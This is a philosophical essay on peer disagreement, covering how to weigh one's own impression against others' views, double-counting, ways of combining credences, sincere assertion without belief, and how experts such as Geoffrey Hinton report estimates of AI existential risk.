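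But in Kelly's case the two readings are the only evidence anyone has, while Nadia has the arguments as well as six readings, her own and the five researchers'. The blog post *Formulating Theories of Peer Disagreement* (2011) uses this point to explain that opponents of the equal weight view can give their own judgement and a peer's exactly the same weight, or even no weight at all, and still insist that the evidence behind the judgements counts. A common misunderstanding is that they must think their own judgement is better evidence than the peer's.

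Enoch (2011), in *Not Just A Truthometer*, objects to regarding oneself as merely a device with a certain chance of being right. One reason to agree is that assessing one's own reliability also takes judgement. When Nadia decides how far to trust her 0.40, she makes another judgement, and she could ask how reliable that one is too. Eventually she has to use her judgement without measuring it first. She can still correct for a fault she knows about, just as someone can tell the time from a watch they know runs five minutes fast.

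*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our powers of reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently allow for genuine uncertainty about what it is rational to believe. People ask whether Nadia's 0.40 is reasonable, and news that she is tired or biased is supposed to make her doubt the answer. Nobody asks this about a thermometer's reading of 68, only whether it is accurate.

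The thermometer model helps Nadia decide how much weight to give her estimate relative to other people's, which is how Christensen uses his independent hypothetical credence. It doesn't help her form the estimate, because for that she has to think about AI rather than about herself.

### Whether the judgement replaces the reasons

Nadia now has the arguments and the fact that she judged them to support 0.40. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks how many pieces of evidence a person in this position has, and there seem to be good reasons against every answer. Other people can treat her judgement as evidence, so it would be strange if she couldn't. But if she counts both the judgement and the arguments, she seems to count the arguments twice. And she can't count only the judgement, because people shouldn't ignore evidence they have.

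The idea of *screening off* offers a way out. A detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime because they would show that she was there. If the detective already knows that she was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints no longer make any difference to whether she is guilty. In terms of probability, her presence *C* screens off the fingerprints *B* from her guilt *A*, because

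P(*A* given *B* and *C*) = P(*A* given *C*).

Nadia's judgement may screen off the arguments, so that they matter only because they led to it, just as the fingerprints mattered only because of what they led to. Or the arguments may screen off the judgement, so that once she has them, the fact that she made the judgement adds nothing. Either way, she avoids counting anything twice.

Weatherson argues that judgements do not screen off evidence, and that this is a problem for several popular theories. One is Elga's version of the equal weight view, which forbids Nadia to demote the researchers on the grounds that they have misread the arguments. Weatherson thinks this may be an excellent reason to demote them if she still has the arguments and can see how they apply. The easiest explanation of why she can't is that her judgement has replaced the arguments. Weatherson thinks Christensen's verdicts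 about drugs have the same basis. If a person still has premises that logically guarantee a conclusion, it is hard to see how news of a drug could count against that conclusion.

Weatherson uses an example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga to show what is wrong with letting judgements replace reasons. Their character, AE, has a terrible sense of direction. Even when he knows this and tries to correct for it, he usually takes the wrong road. Egan and Elga conclude that he should suspend judgement at every unfamiliar junction, because any confidence that he should go left would be evidence that he should go right.

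Weatherson describes someone who asks ten people for advice, nine of them experts and one who is usually wrong. If all ten recommend the same thing, the unreliable person's agreement counts slightly against it, but the experts' advice easily outweighs that. It should make little difference if AE himself is the tenth person. But if AE's judgement screened off everything it was based on, the experts' advice would stop counting as soon as he agreed with it.

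This is a good reason to reject the idea that a judgement always replaces the evidence behind it. But Christensen may not need that idea, because Independence restricts only how people assess reliability, and people can still use their reasons for other purposes.

Nadia's judgement is useful to Omar even after he has read everything she has, because it may reveal that he made a mistake in assessing the arguments. If he could assess them perfectly, they would screen off her judgement, meaning that it would add nothing to them. Nadia can make mistakes too, but her judgement gives her no new way to catch them, because it came from her own assessment of the arguments.

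### Counting ballots

A vote count shows when using both an impression and the reasons behind it is double-counting. The ballots are like the reasons, and a person's count of them is like an impression. If Nadia counts 400 votes for a candidate, she can't add her count to the ballots and report 800. Looking at the number on her clipboard doesn't give her better grounds for 400 either. If Omar counts the same ballots and also gets 400, there are still only 400 votes, but both of them can be more confident of the total.

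If the box burns, Nadia should rely on the number on her clipboard, just as someone who has forgotten the arguments can rely on a remembered impression instead. And if she knows that she tends to count 5% too high, she can correct her total to about 380. The correction uses a fact about her counting, but she replaces the old number with the new one rather than adding them together. Double-counting occurs only when somebody uses the impression to increase the support the reasons already provided.

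Averaging six estimates to get 0.15 passes this test because Nadia's reading of the arguments is counted once. The crude version of Kelly's view, which gave her 0.21, fails it. That formula gave the arguments the weight of two people, but she could enter only what she thought they supported, so her reading was counted three times. Someone who knew independently what the arguments supported could use the formula without double-counting, but Nadia doesn't have that knowledge.

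### Two doctors

Other people can use Nadia's impression as a second count of the ballots, as long as they know that it is one. Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* gives the example of Ash and Violet, who are equally good at diagnosing patients. When they disagree, Violet always sticks to her diagnosis and Ash always suspends judgement. They examine the same patient, and Ash concludes that *p* while Violet concludes that not-*p*. After they tell each other their conclusions, Ash becomes undecided. The patient then asks both what they believe, hears that one is undecided and the other thinks not-*p*, and takes not-*p* to be the best guess.

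The patient has counted Violet's judgement twice, once from Violet and once through its effect on Ash. The two doctors are equally good and reached opposite conclusions, so the patient has no reason to favour either. Barnett recommends combining the doctors' inclinations instead of their beliefs. A doctor who expects the patient to weigh a second opinion equally against the first may therefore do better to report an inclination. This advice doesn't depend on who is right about peer disagreement, because the patient lacks the doctors' evidence and all sides agree that such a person should take account of both opinions.

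The distortion can be large even when everyone involved is being reasonable. Suppose five people have independent impressions of 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% about some risk. The average is 18%. Now suppose that the person at 50% speaks first, and each of the others moves halfway towards that number before answering. They report 50%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 30%, and the average is 34%. The first speaker's impression makes up a fifth of the average directly, and half of each of the other four fifths, so its total weight is

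1/5 + 4 × (1/2 × 1/5) = 0.6.

One person has 60% of the weight, and each of the others has 10%.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. If there were 99 others instead of four, all with impressions of 10%, the average impression would be 10.4%. But if all 99 had moved halfway to the first speaker, the average would be 30.2%, and the first speaker's impression would still have just over half the weight. The answers would also look more reliable than they were, because 99 people would agree exactly. Somebody who knew exactly how far each person had moved could work out the original impressions, but people rarely know this even about themselves.

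### Ash's vote

Voting gives a more precise test of when an impression is worth having. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that when a jury chooses between two verdicts by majority vote, a larger jury is more likely to be right, provided each juror is right more than half the time, independently of the others. Such a group can be more reliable than its best member, but not if everyone copies that member.

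Barnett's logic team shows how. Violet is right 90% of the time, the other four players are right 75% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If Violet is right, the team needs at least two of the other four to be right, which has a probability of about 0.949. If she is wrong, it needs at least three, which has a probability of about 0.738. So the team is right with probability

0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 ≈ 0.928.

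If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time, as often as she is. Barnett gives these figures, rounding the first to 93%, and says that with numbers like these Ash does best to vote for her own answer, *p*, even though she thinks Violet is probably right.

But Ash controls only her own vote. If she alone copies Violet, Violet's answer has two votes from the start. When Violet is right, the team needs only one of the remaining three players to be right as well, and when she is wrong, it needs all three. The probability that the team is right is

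0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.422 ≈ 0.928,

and without rounding it is exactly the same as before. On Barnett's numbers, Ash gains nothing by voting for *p*, though she loses nothing either.

The odds explain the tie. An ordinary player is right three times for every time they are wrong, and Violet is right nine times. Since 3 × 3 = 9, her answer is worth exactly two ordinary answers. Ash's vote matters only when the other four players are split two against two, and copying Violet makes a difference only if she disagrees with Ash's own answer. In that case, three ordinary answers, including Ash's, support *p*, while Violet's answer and one ordinary answer oppose it. The two sides are equally likely to be right.

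If Violet is slightly less reliable, say 85%, her answer carries less weight than two ordinary ones, and Barnett's conclusion holds for Ash's single vote too. When Ash's vote is decisive in this way, the odds are 27 to 17 in favour of *p*, a probability of about 0.61, even though Ash, knowing only her own answer and Violet's, should give *p* about 0.35. If Violet is more than 90% reliable, Ash should copy her.

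| Violet's reliability | All vote for their own answers | Only Ash copies Violet | All copy Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

Barnett's policy of voting for one's inclination is still good for the whole team when Violet is 90% reliable. One player can copy Violet harmlessly, but if a second does, Violet's answer always has a majority and the team's reliability drops to 90%. So Ash has some reason to vote for *p* if she suspects that somebody else has looked at Violet's sheet.

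All these figures assume that the players' mistakes are independent. Barnett points out that Violet might go wrong only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either. Violet would then be right whenever they disagreed, so Ash's answer would never correct hers. An impression is useful to a group when it is right in some cases where the others are wrong, and a person can think entirely for themselves without ever being right in those cases.

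### When averaging goes wrong

Most of the examples so far combine probabilities by averaging them, but an average can be a poor summary of what a group knows. Christensen's friends at 0.92 and 0.91 should both become more confident than either was, yet an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call it *synergy* when the right answer lies outside that range. If you and a friend watch a close horse race and each of you is 0.8 confident that Horse A won, you should both be more confident after talking.

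They also describe other faults in averaging. One is that your final credence depends on the order in which you meet people, which shouldn't matter. Suppose your credence is 0.3, and you meet peers with credences of 0.5 and 0.8. If you average with the first and then with the second, you end up at 0.6. In the other order, you end up at 0.525, and if you meet both at once, at about 0.533.

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying instead. If two people have credences *p* and *q*, both should move to

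*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

This is the same as multiplying their odds. For 0.92 and 0.91 the odds are 11.5 and about 10.1, which multiply to about 116, or a probability of 0.991. The two spectators at the horse race would move from 0.8 to about 0.94. Multiplying the odds in any order gives the same result.

The rule is a shortcut for Bayes' rule, and it gives the right answer if other people's reports are evidence of a particular kind. Suppose your friend rounds every credence to the nearest tenth. You think there is a 9 in 55 chance that she will report 0.9 about a claim if it is true, and a 1 in 55 chance if it is false. Hearing 0.9 should then multiply your odds by 9, and a credence of 0.9 is itself equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues assume that the multiplier matches the reported odds in this way for every number she might report. For the rule's simplest form,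 they also assume that people have completely independent evidence and respond to it equally reliably. They offer the rule as a heuristic and don't claim that it gives reasonable results in every case.

For Nadia it would give an absurd one. Her odds are 2/3 and each researcher's are 1/9, so the combined odds are

2/3 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 1/89,000.

Six people who each think that a catastrophe has at least a 10% chance would have to agree that it is almost impossible.

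One cause is that the rule treats 0.5 as the neutral starting point, so that anyone who reports less than 0.5 counts as having evidence against the claim. But people often start much lower. Suppose two researchers both began at 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each then found separate evidence that raised their probability to 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 19/9. Someone who started at 0.05 and had both pieces would have odds of

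1/19 × (19/9)² ≈ 0.23,

or a probability of about 0.19. The simple multiplicative rule gives about 0.01, and the average is 0.10. To know which is right, one has to know where the researchers started, and a report of "10%" doesn't contain that information. Easwaran and colleagues modify their rule to allow for background knowledge that people share, but it then requires more information.

The other cause is that the researchers have all read the same arguments. For opinions about objective chances, such as a coin's bias towards heads, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that multiplying adds the other person's evidence to your own. If you have seen ten tosses of the coin and I have seen ten others, this is what we want. But if we watched the same ten tosses, multiplying would count them as twenty.

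Shared evidence doesn't always rule out multiplying, though. Multiplying seems roughly right for Christensen's friends, who have the same evidence. Each friend is uncertain because they may have made a mistake, and if their mistakes are independent, they are unlikely to both be wrong. By contrast, two people who know that 92 of the 100 balls in an urn are red are uncertain about the draw, not about their own reasoning. Both are 0.92 confident that the next ball will be red, and neither should become more confident on hearing that the other agrees.

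Nadia's researchers are probably more like the people with the urn. If each says 0.10 mainly because the arguments leave the question open, their agreement is a reason to think 0.10 is a good reading of those arguments, but not a reason to go lower. Averaging is a tolerable approximation in this case, but multiplying would be badly wrong. Barnett doesn't recommend simply averaging people's inclinations either. He thinks a full method would have to consider how reliable each person is on the question and how far their inclinations depend on one another, which neither averaging nor multiplying does.

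### Experts who think for themselves

If impressions are most useful when people form them separately, experts may have a duty to form their own. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén argues that they do, because the public has to rely on what experts agree about, and their agreement is better evidence if they didn't simply adopt it from each other. On this view, you may have reason to work out a question yourself for other people's benefit, even though for almost any question somebody else is at least as likely to answer it correctly.

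He imagines that a few powerful scientists proposed that humans are warming the planet, and that every other climate scientist accepted it on their word. A 97% consensus would then give the public no more reason to believe it than the original announcement did. The actual consensus deserves far more trust, because thousands of scientists have assessed the claim for themselves, often using different evidence.

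Suppose ten experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and you thought yes and no equally likely before hearing from them. If all ten independently answer yes, the odds in favour of yes are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 4 to 1. Real experts fall somewhere between these extremes.

Dellsén shows that it is a mistake to judge how independent experts are by how much they disagree. Suppose two people in a community think for themselves and reach opposite conclusions, and half of the others follow one while half follow the other. The community is as divided as it could be, although hardly anybody in it is thinking for themselves. If the followers assessed the question independently, many of them might reach the same answer, and disagreement would fall.

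Dellsén's argument applies only to people whom others consult as experts. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, agrees that society benefits when experts deliberate for themselves, but finds it harder to see how society benefits when novices do. If climate scientists already agree, the public will learn almost nothing from one more amateur's opinion. Matheson thinks novices may still gain something from deliberating. So Omar's afternoon of reading might be worthwhile for him, even if nobody else should give much weight to his 0.70.

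It doesn't follow that experts should *believe* whatever they conclude on their own. Allan Hazlett and others have argued that non-deferential belief is good for a community, and that this counts against theories on which people ought to defer. Barnett reports that Hazlett thinks a case much like the logic team's suggests that Ash might have reason to believe her own answer. But Violet is right 90% of the time and Ash 75%, so when they disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 that Violet is right. The benefit to the team gives Ash a reason to vote for *p*, but it doesn't make *p* more likely to be true.

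Barnett proposes that experts can form their own inclinations and still defer in what they believe. This would preserve most of what Dellsén and Hazlett value, provided that the experts report their inclinations. If a panel of climate scientists publishes only what its members believe after hearing one another, the public can't tell whether the members made thousands of separate assessments or only a few that most members deferred to. Nadia has the same problem with the researchers. She knows that they cluster near 0.10, but unless she knows what each of them thought before hearing from the others, she can't tell how many independent opinions she has heard.

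## Whether one can sincerely state a view one does not believe

Barnett wants experts to report what they make of the evidence even when, after hearing from their colleagues, they no longer believe it. That can sound like asking them to be insincere. Anyone who defends a position that many able people reject faces the same difficulty, which comes from a short argument:

1. A person who sincerely asserts a view believes it.
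2. When enough well-informed people reject a view, it is irrational to believe it.
3. So anyone who keeps asserting such a view is either insincere or irrational.

Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, discusses a closely related argument, which he calls the "Sincere Philosopher's Dilemma". He grants the second premise to explore what would follow for philosophy if it were true. The premise depends on conciliationism and on the assumption that conciliationism applies to philosophical disagreements. Christensen thinks it does, partly because many of the people who disagree with him on one question agree with him on others, so he could hardly suppose that the people on his side are always the cleverer or more honest ones.

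Barnett doubts the first premise. Suppose that believing something means being more than 0.75 confident of it, and that you get 74% of a certain kind of maths problem right and know this. You don't quite believe your answers, but you are surely sincere when you give them. This example doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone who takes many critics seriously may end up with confidence far below 0.74.

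### What an assertion requires

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to assert something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the main proposals. Timothy Williamson holds that you should assert only what you know. Jonathan Kvanvig requires a justified belief, which may be false. Jennifer Lackey requires only that it be reasonable for you to believe what you say, whether or not you do. Sanford Goldberg thinks the standard varies with context.

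An observation by G. E. Moore supports the stricter proposals. It would be absurd to say sentences such as "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do," even though both halves could be true. Moore's explanation was that by asserting that dogs bark you imply that you know it, and you then deny even believing it.

Lackey's proposal allows people to assert things they don't believe, but it is meant for people whose evidence is good enough for belief. In her best-known example, a teacher whose religion keeps her from believing in evolution tells her pupils that it happened, because she can see that the evidence supports it. The proposal doesn't help someone who gives up a belief because of disagreement, since they are in the opposite position. They still feel drawn to the view, but it would not be reasonable for them to believe it.

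Another way out is to say that belief requires very little. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine that Liam is wondering what food John will bring, and thinks Indian is 55% likely, Chinese 25%, Thai 15% and Italian 5%. If asked, he can properly answer, "I think he'll bring Indian." They argue that people can sometimes believe things that are less than 50% likely. If so, many philosophers can rationally believe their contested views, as long as they think each view is more likely than its rivals.

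Goldberg gives a similar account of having a view in philosophy, though he doesn't call the attitude belief. As Barnett reports it, you *speculate* that something is true if you think it more likely than not but recognise that your evidence doesn't justify belief. Goldberg thinks you must at least speculate that a view is true to hold it, but that speculating isn't enough, because people who hold a philosophical view usually defend it more persistently than a speculator would.

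Barnett objects that "more likely than not" is too demanding when there are more than two options. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, a conciliationist should give each a probability of about 1/3, and by that standard nobody could hold any of them. We could require only that people think their own theory is the most likely, as Liam does about Indian food. But then whether you hold a view may depend on how we list the options. If the three theories have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first is the most likely option when we list all three, but not when the only options are that it is true or that it is false.

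Barnett's main objection is that people can hold views they think are probably wrong. In his example, Pat is a physicalist, someone who thinks everything, including the mind, is physical. Most experts agree with her at first, but later most come to favour dualism, the view that the mind is something more. Pat has followed the new arguments and finds them weak, but she respects the people who accept them, and her confidence in physicalism falls below 0.5. It would be strange if she stopped being a physicalist at that point, since the arguments for physicalism still seem better to her. Goldberg finds something "slightly perverse" in defending a view one regards as a long shot. Barnett feels this too, but thinks cases like Pat's show that it is less of a problem than it seems.

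### A one-boxer who would bet on two boxes

Barnett's example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box nearly always get the million. Two-boxers reply that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 either way.

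Barnett is a one-boxer who would probably bet on two-boxing. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, he says that his credence in one-boxing is probably below ½, but that it is still the view he can best defend. He concludes that a philosophical view can be an inclination, and that people can hold it sincerely and even passionately without believing it.

Sincerity here means more than not lying. Barnett contrasts competitive debaters, who may argue equally well for whichever side they are assigned, with philosophers, whose own thinking has led them to the views they defend. He admits that Pat is not fully sincere in one way, since she thinks dualism is more likely to be true.

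A referee raised the case of a juror who must disregard an illegally obtained video of the crime. On the remaining evidence, she judges that the defendant is innocent. She wouldn't be sincere if she said so, although she has set evidence aside just as Pat has. Barnett answers that the two kinds of evidence have different effects. The video shows that the defendant did it, so his innocence no longer seems right to the juror in any sense. Other philosophers' opinions give Pat a reason to distrust her reasoning, but she still has that reasoning and can't see what is wrong with it. She would have plenty to say in defense of physicalism, but if she had to defend dualism, she might feel as though she were trying to trick people.

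This is a good answer, and it implies that Pat's sincerity depends on her still finding the arguments persuasive. If she remembered only that physicalism used to seem right to her, she would be more like the debater.

Philosophers may also have to set aside disagreement that they only expect. Barnett imagines Erika, who thinks of a question that no philosopher seems to have considered. One answer seems right to her, but she expects philosophers she respects to disagree about it as soon as they hear of it, so she divides her confidence equally among the possible answers. If she ignored only actual disagreement, she would still have no view, so Barnett lets her ignore expected disagreement too. But if she knows that she tends to overrate elegant theories, he thinks she should usually correct for this. He treats the two cases differently because if everybody allowed for disagreement, everybody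 would end up undecided and nobody would pursue the less popular ideas, whereas people can correct their individual biases and still disagree. He admits that this doesn't give a precise rule.

Barnett has shown that people can sincerely hold a view without believing it, but it is less clear that they can flatly assert it. He suggests that an assertion in philosophy may be warranted if it is based on a rational inclination. Yet "Taking one box is rational, but I don't believe that it is" sounds almost as bad in a philosophy seminar as anywhere else, while "I'm a one-boxer, but I'd bet on two-boxing" sounds fine. Someone who says the latter is telling people which side they defend, and listeners needn't assume that the speaker believes it. Philosophers may sometimes hear a flat statement this way, but most other people will not.

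### Publishing without belief

Authors usually state their published claims without hedging. Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, again defends philosophers who publish claims they don't believe, as she first did in 2019. Referees usually judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, and they should not change their verdict if they later learn that the author has also argued for the opposite view. A rule requiring authors to believe their claims would also favour arrogant authors over humble ones and make it harder for conciliationists to publish anything.

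Will Fleisher, who thinks philosophers can *endorse* a view for the sake of inquiry without believing it, accepts part of this. (*Defense of Endorsement* lists acceptance and hypothesising among the other proposed substitutes for belief.) He thinks authors may publish without belief when they are trying to promote debate, but not when they are giving readers evidence to take on trust. In his example, Nelson writes an encyclopedia article without reading most of the papers he describes, and so doesn't believe much of what he writes. Plakias replies that Nelson's fault was skipping the reading. She adds that the same sentence may give a student evidence and invite an expert to argue.

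Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, objects that authors who doubt their own claims usually have a reason for their doubt, and that hiding that reason withholds evidence. Suppose a philosopher thinks that torture is always wrong but that one popular objection to it fails. She publishes a criticism of that objection as "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and leaves out the better objections she knows. This seems clearly misleading, even if her argument is sound.

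Sarıhan is more lenient towards conciliationists who doubt every philosophical claim because philosophers disagree about nearly everything. Such doubts reveal no particular weakness in the claim an author is defending. The author could add a footnote saying that she believes no philosophical claims, but that there are good reasons to prefer this one to the alternatives. Philosophers hardly need the footnote, because they know that their field is divided.

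Pat's doubts are more specific. She has lost confidence in physicalism because experts on the mind have turned against it and may have found a mistake. So she should also hesitate to say there are good reasons to prefer physicalism, but she can safely say she finds the arguments for it more persuasive.

Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, recommends qualifications of this kind. Buckwalter thinks that authors should believe their central claims, partly because people tend to form beliefs in response to evidence, so an author's belief in a claim is at least slight evidence that it is true. An author who can't believe a strong claim can publish a weaker one. For example, someone who rejects a theory can still publish the claim that a certain objection to it fails. Buckwalter also discusses the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays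 were made of matter. Bragg's letters suggest that he considered this only the best available model, and he hedged at least some of his published claims accordingly.

Plakias doubts that authors can always solve the problem by hedging, because she suspects that hedged papers are harder to publish and attract less attention. This is plausible given a finding Basu cites in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, that the use of positive words such as "novel" and "innovative" in biomedical abstracts rose by 880% between 1974 and 2015. Basu, however, takes the rise as a sign that the pressure to publish encourages exaggeration, and argues that authors should believe what they argue for or at least be committed to it. Barnett's one-boxer might well meet that requirement.

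Plakias also points out that some authors doubt themselves rather than their arguments. She imagines Rayna, an insecure philosopher who publishes a correct argument. Critics destroy what little confidence she had, but she keeps defending the argument because her job depends on it. Telling Rayna to match her claims to her confidence won't help much if she doesn't trust her own judgement of how confident to be. But she can probably say truthfully that she has looked for a mistake and not found one.

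### Why popularity is not an argument

Most philosophers are compatibilists, meaning they think people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did. Yet a paper that defended compatibilism by citing a survey would be unacceptable. This is puzzling if philosophers are trying to get their readers to believe things, because the opinions of thousands of experts are evidence.

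According to Barnett, a philosophical argument aims to change the reader's inclination rather than their belief. A survey showing that most philosophers are compatibilists may make you more confident of compatibilism, but it is the wrong kind of evidence for such an argument because it can't by itself make compatibilism seem right to you when you consider the arguments.

Ranalli, in *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief*, takes the more traditional view that philosophers offer arguments for people to believe as well as to think about. This seems true of many philosophers. Someone who argues that eating meat is wrong, for example, usually wants readers to believe it and stop. Such a philosopher could still explain why papers shouldn't cite surveys of opinion. As Plakias says, a famous philosopher's belief is at best a sign that there is other evidence, and a paper is supposed to supply that evidence.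 Also, if papers counted opinions, a view could become more popular just because it was already popular. Barnett's explanation is therefore plausible but not the only one.

### A theory that tells people to doubt it

Barnett also uses his explanation to defend conciliationism against an objection he traces to Alvin Plantinga. The objection is that many excellent epistemologists reject conciliationism, so by its own standards conciliationists should not be confident of it. Barnett replies that this is another argument from popularity. It may show that conciliationists can't rationally be confident in their theory. But if having a philosophical view is a matter of inclination, the argument gives them no reason to change their view, and it reveals no more of a flaw in conciliationism than a survey would reveal in a theory of free will.

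This answers a critic who says that conciliationists must stop defending their theory. It doesn't answer a critic who says only that conciliationists can't rationally *believe* it. Barnett agrees with that critic, and his reply is about inclination rather than belief.

The objection is also more than an argument from popularity. A survey showing that most philosophers reject a theory of free will might lower your confidence in the theory, but the theory doesn't require that response. Conciliationism does require you to become less confident in it if you learn that most philosophers reject it, and some philosophers think this is a defect whatever the actual survey results are. They can make the same point about an imaginary world where everyone rejects conciliationism.

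Christensen addresses this version in his interview with 3:16 AM, using a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you think casually about a question for a few minutes while high and form a belief. You then learn that 100 sober, smarter and better-informed people have thought hard about the question and have all independently rejected your answer. Under Minimal Humility, you can't rationally keep your belief. Hardly anyone would deny the principle. But if you had come to believe Minimal Humility itself while high, and 100 such people had rejected it, the principle would require you to give it up. So a principle can be true even if it requires people to doubt it in some circumstances.

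This reply is more convincing than Barnett's because it is about whether conciliationism is true, but it doesn't remove all the difficulties. Some critics argue that conciliationism's requirements are incompatible, since people who follow it must give way in disagreements but must also trust it less when the disagreement is about conciliationism itself. Barnett mentions this objection but doesn't try to answer it.

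Christensen accepts that the disagreement is a reason for him to doubt conciliationism. If he is right to suspect that he is still a bit too confident of it, he is slightly irrational by his own standards. But he isn't insincere, and nobody who reads the interview will be misled, because he calls himself a conciliationist and also says how much he doubts the view.

### Finding the right words

Ordinary hedges don't let someone like Barnett sincerely state his view. According to *Hedging in Discourse*, a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and a hedge replaces that signal with another. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, adds that hedging changes what listeners are entitled to conclude and reduces the speaker's responsibility. But "I think one-boxing is right" still signals belief, and "one-boxing is probably right" means that it is more likely than not.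 Barnett accepts neither. He could truthfully say that one-boxing *might* be right, but he could say the same of two-boxing, so this wouldn't show which view he favors.

"It seems to me that one-boxing is right" is true, but listeners may take it as a statement of belief, because people often use "it seems to me" to state a belief politely, as in "It seems to me that we've missed the train." Barnett can prevent this by adding "but I'd bet against it". Without that addition, "My own reading of the arguments favours one-boxing" is clearer, because it makes clear whose judgement this is and what it is based on. "The arguments favour one-boxing" would claim too much. Nadia's "I get 40% when I weigh the arguments myself" also shows whose judgement it is and what it is based on.

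In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2019) ask whether a hedged assertion is a genuine assertion or some other kind of speech act. The question does not arise for "My own reading favours one-boxing", which is a plain assertion about the speaker. Barnett believes it and presumably knows it, so he can assert it sincerely and satisfy even Williamson's norm. Other philosophers' disagreement about Newcomb's problem gives him no reason to doubt it, so the argument at the start of this section no longer applies to him.

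A true statement about one's own reading can mislead people who need to know what to do. Barnett imagines Holly, one of 50 doctors who treat and research an illness. She and four others judge from the data that drug Y works better, while the other 45 favour drug X, and in the past the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly has good reason to do her research on Y, but she should give her patients X. When the doctors meet to plan their research, she can say "My own reading of the data favours Y" without adding a recommendation. If she says only that to a patient, the patient will probably ask for Y, so she must add that she recommends X.

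## Reporting a personal estimate of AI risk

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton took questions from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 38 minutes into the recording, he said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%. He said he doesn't give people that number because others think the risk is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10 to 20% was plausible.

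Hinton seems to be in Nadia's position, with an independent impression above 50% and an all-things-considered belief of 10 to 20%. But his words could also mean that he believes the risk is above 50% and gives a lower number out of respect for his colleagues. "I actually think" normally introduces a belief, and he was explaining what he *tells people* about the risk. Finding out how he would bet would normally settle this, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

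In an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton refused to give a number for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He joked that it was between 0 and 100%, and would add only that it was not inconceivable.

Since 2024 Hinton has mostly given the lower range, usually with a caveat. TechSpot reported that in April 2025 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% and called this "just a wild guess". In a July interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he accepted a figure of about 20% for a catastrophe within 20 years but said that such numbers were all gut feelings. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A Chinese report of the same interview,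 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), adds that he said nobody knows how to estimate the risk properly and that it would be silly to put it at 1%.

### What one number leaves out

Hinton gave METR two estimates, but people who quote him usually give only one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, lists him at more than 50%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists him at 10 to 20%. Both quotations are accurate, but someone who saw only the higher number would think he expects a catastrophe, while someone who saw only the lower one would think he judges the arguments much as Elon Musk does, whom Axios puts at up to 20%.

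Hinton's two numbers together show how much weight he gives other people's opinions. A probability above 50% means odds above 1, while 20% and 10% are odds of 1/4 and 1/9. So if the lower range is his belief, he must think the opinions of the people he knows count against a catastrophe by a factor of more than 4, and perhaps more than 9. Someone who suspected that those people had mostly copied one another could use a smaller factor and end up closer to 50%, but only if they knew both numbers.

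A change of mind can also be hard to see when someone reports only one number. Hinton told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, but the probability he gives has hardly moved since 2024. His own reading of the arguments may have stayed the same, or it may have become gloomier while the people he knows became calmer. He may also be repeating a familiar figure. We would have a better idea which it was if he had given both numbers each time.

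### Rules for reporting

Aird's rule is to keep track of both numbers and make clear which one you are reporting. Otherwise, people can double-count opinions. In Gregory Lewis's example, Charlie averages his own credence with Adam's and Beatrice's, but Beatrice has already averaged hers with Adam's, so Charlie counts Adam one and a half times.

Lewis thought that people should usually publish the credence they reach by their own lights and keep the one adjusted for other people's views for private use. Claire Zabel agreed that double-counting was an essential point, but preferred that people state both. If they stated only one, she thought it should be their own view of the evidence. She worried that calls for modesty would push people into publishing only their adjusted number. Many reasonable people she knew had never explicitly thought of the distinction, but sensed that something would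 be lost if they gave only the adjusted number, even though it felt truer. Lewis accepted that calls for modesty carried this risk, but thought that most people outside their circle were too immodest for it to matter much yet.

Zabel's preference seems right, partly because, as another reader pointed out, someone who publishes one credence and acts on another looks either dishonest or bad at following their own beliefs. If Nadia tells everybody 40% and then plans her life around 15%, people who notice will reasonably wonder whether she was exaggerating. She can avoid this by giving both numbers at the start.

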